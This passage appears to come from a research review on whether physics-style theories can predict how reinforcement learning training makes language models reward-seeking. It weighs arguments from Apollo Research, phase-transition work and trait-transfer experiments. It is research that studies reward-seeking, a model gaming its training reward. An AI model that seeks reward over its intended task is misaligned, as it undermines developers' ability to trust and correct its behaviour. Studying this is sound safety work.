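A predictive theory would be useful because tests of existing models are a limited guide to future ones. In its *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research says it has made evaluations its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now studies how trends such as longer reinforcement learning tasks shape behaviour. Snell and colleagues' results partly answer Apollo's objection, since tests on fine-tuned small models can help predict slightly larger ones. But those results are about skills, and Apollo is mainly concerned with what future models will prefer to do.

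Lavie and colleagues use physics to make a different argument, that a theory could identify in advance the first-order transitions that may come without warning. That would help a developer decide where to space checkpoints closely or add safeguards early. The argument is sound for their copy head, because they can calculate its effective loss. Nobody has an effective loss for reward-seeking, so the theory can't yet be used to predict which kind of transition to expect, or whether there is one.

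*Physics of RL* makes the most ambitious claim, expressing the hope that alignment will become an exact science. It argues that this is possible only if most details of training average out and a few large-scale quantities control the result. Engels and Nanda's experiments challenge this view, because changing who wrote the answers to a small set of prompts removed a behaviour that a developer would care about. A defender could reply that the teacher's own traits are the large-scale quantity, and that filtering failed because it was applied to individual examples. Researchers could test that reply by checking whether the teacher's traits predict the student's across many teachers and datasets.

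Other critics think the field lacks the right concepts. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that the current language for describing models holds back alignment science, and that better language would probably follow the dynamics of training more closely. This argument supports the research as much as it criticises it. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, is more sceptical of theories in which circuits compete for survival during training, because their predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit. Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by defining reward-seeking through behaviour. But their measure can't detect a circuit before it affects behaviour, so it can't provide the early warning that made the copy head useful.

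Researchers also disagree about where to look for evidence. The post on the physics of reinforcement learning describes testing such theories on existing large training runs as "hopelessly difficult", because researchers cannot isolate any single assumption in them. It proposes using small language models in which researchers set the advantage of reward-seeking, its starting probability and its transfer between tasks, then check whether the equations predict the outcome. The Olmo result suggests that these tests should include more than one family of models. A useful first result would be a forecast of the number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over, published before the run.

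Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. This uncertainty leaves governments with what they call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. For the three behaviours examined here, researchers can currently use the equations to help choose what to measure and identify training choices that might increase the risk, but not to predict a date that a government or developer could use to decide when to act.
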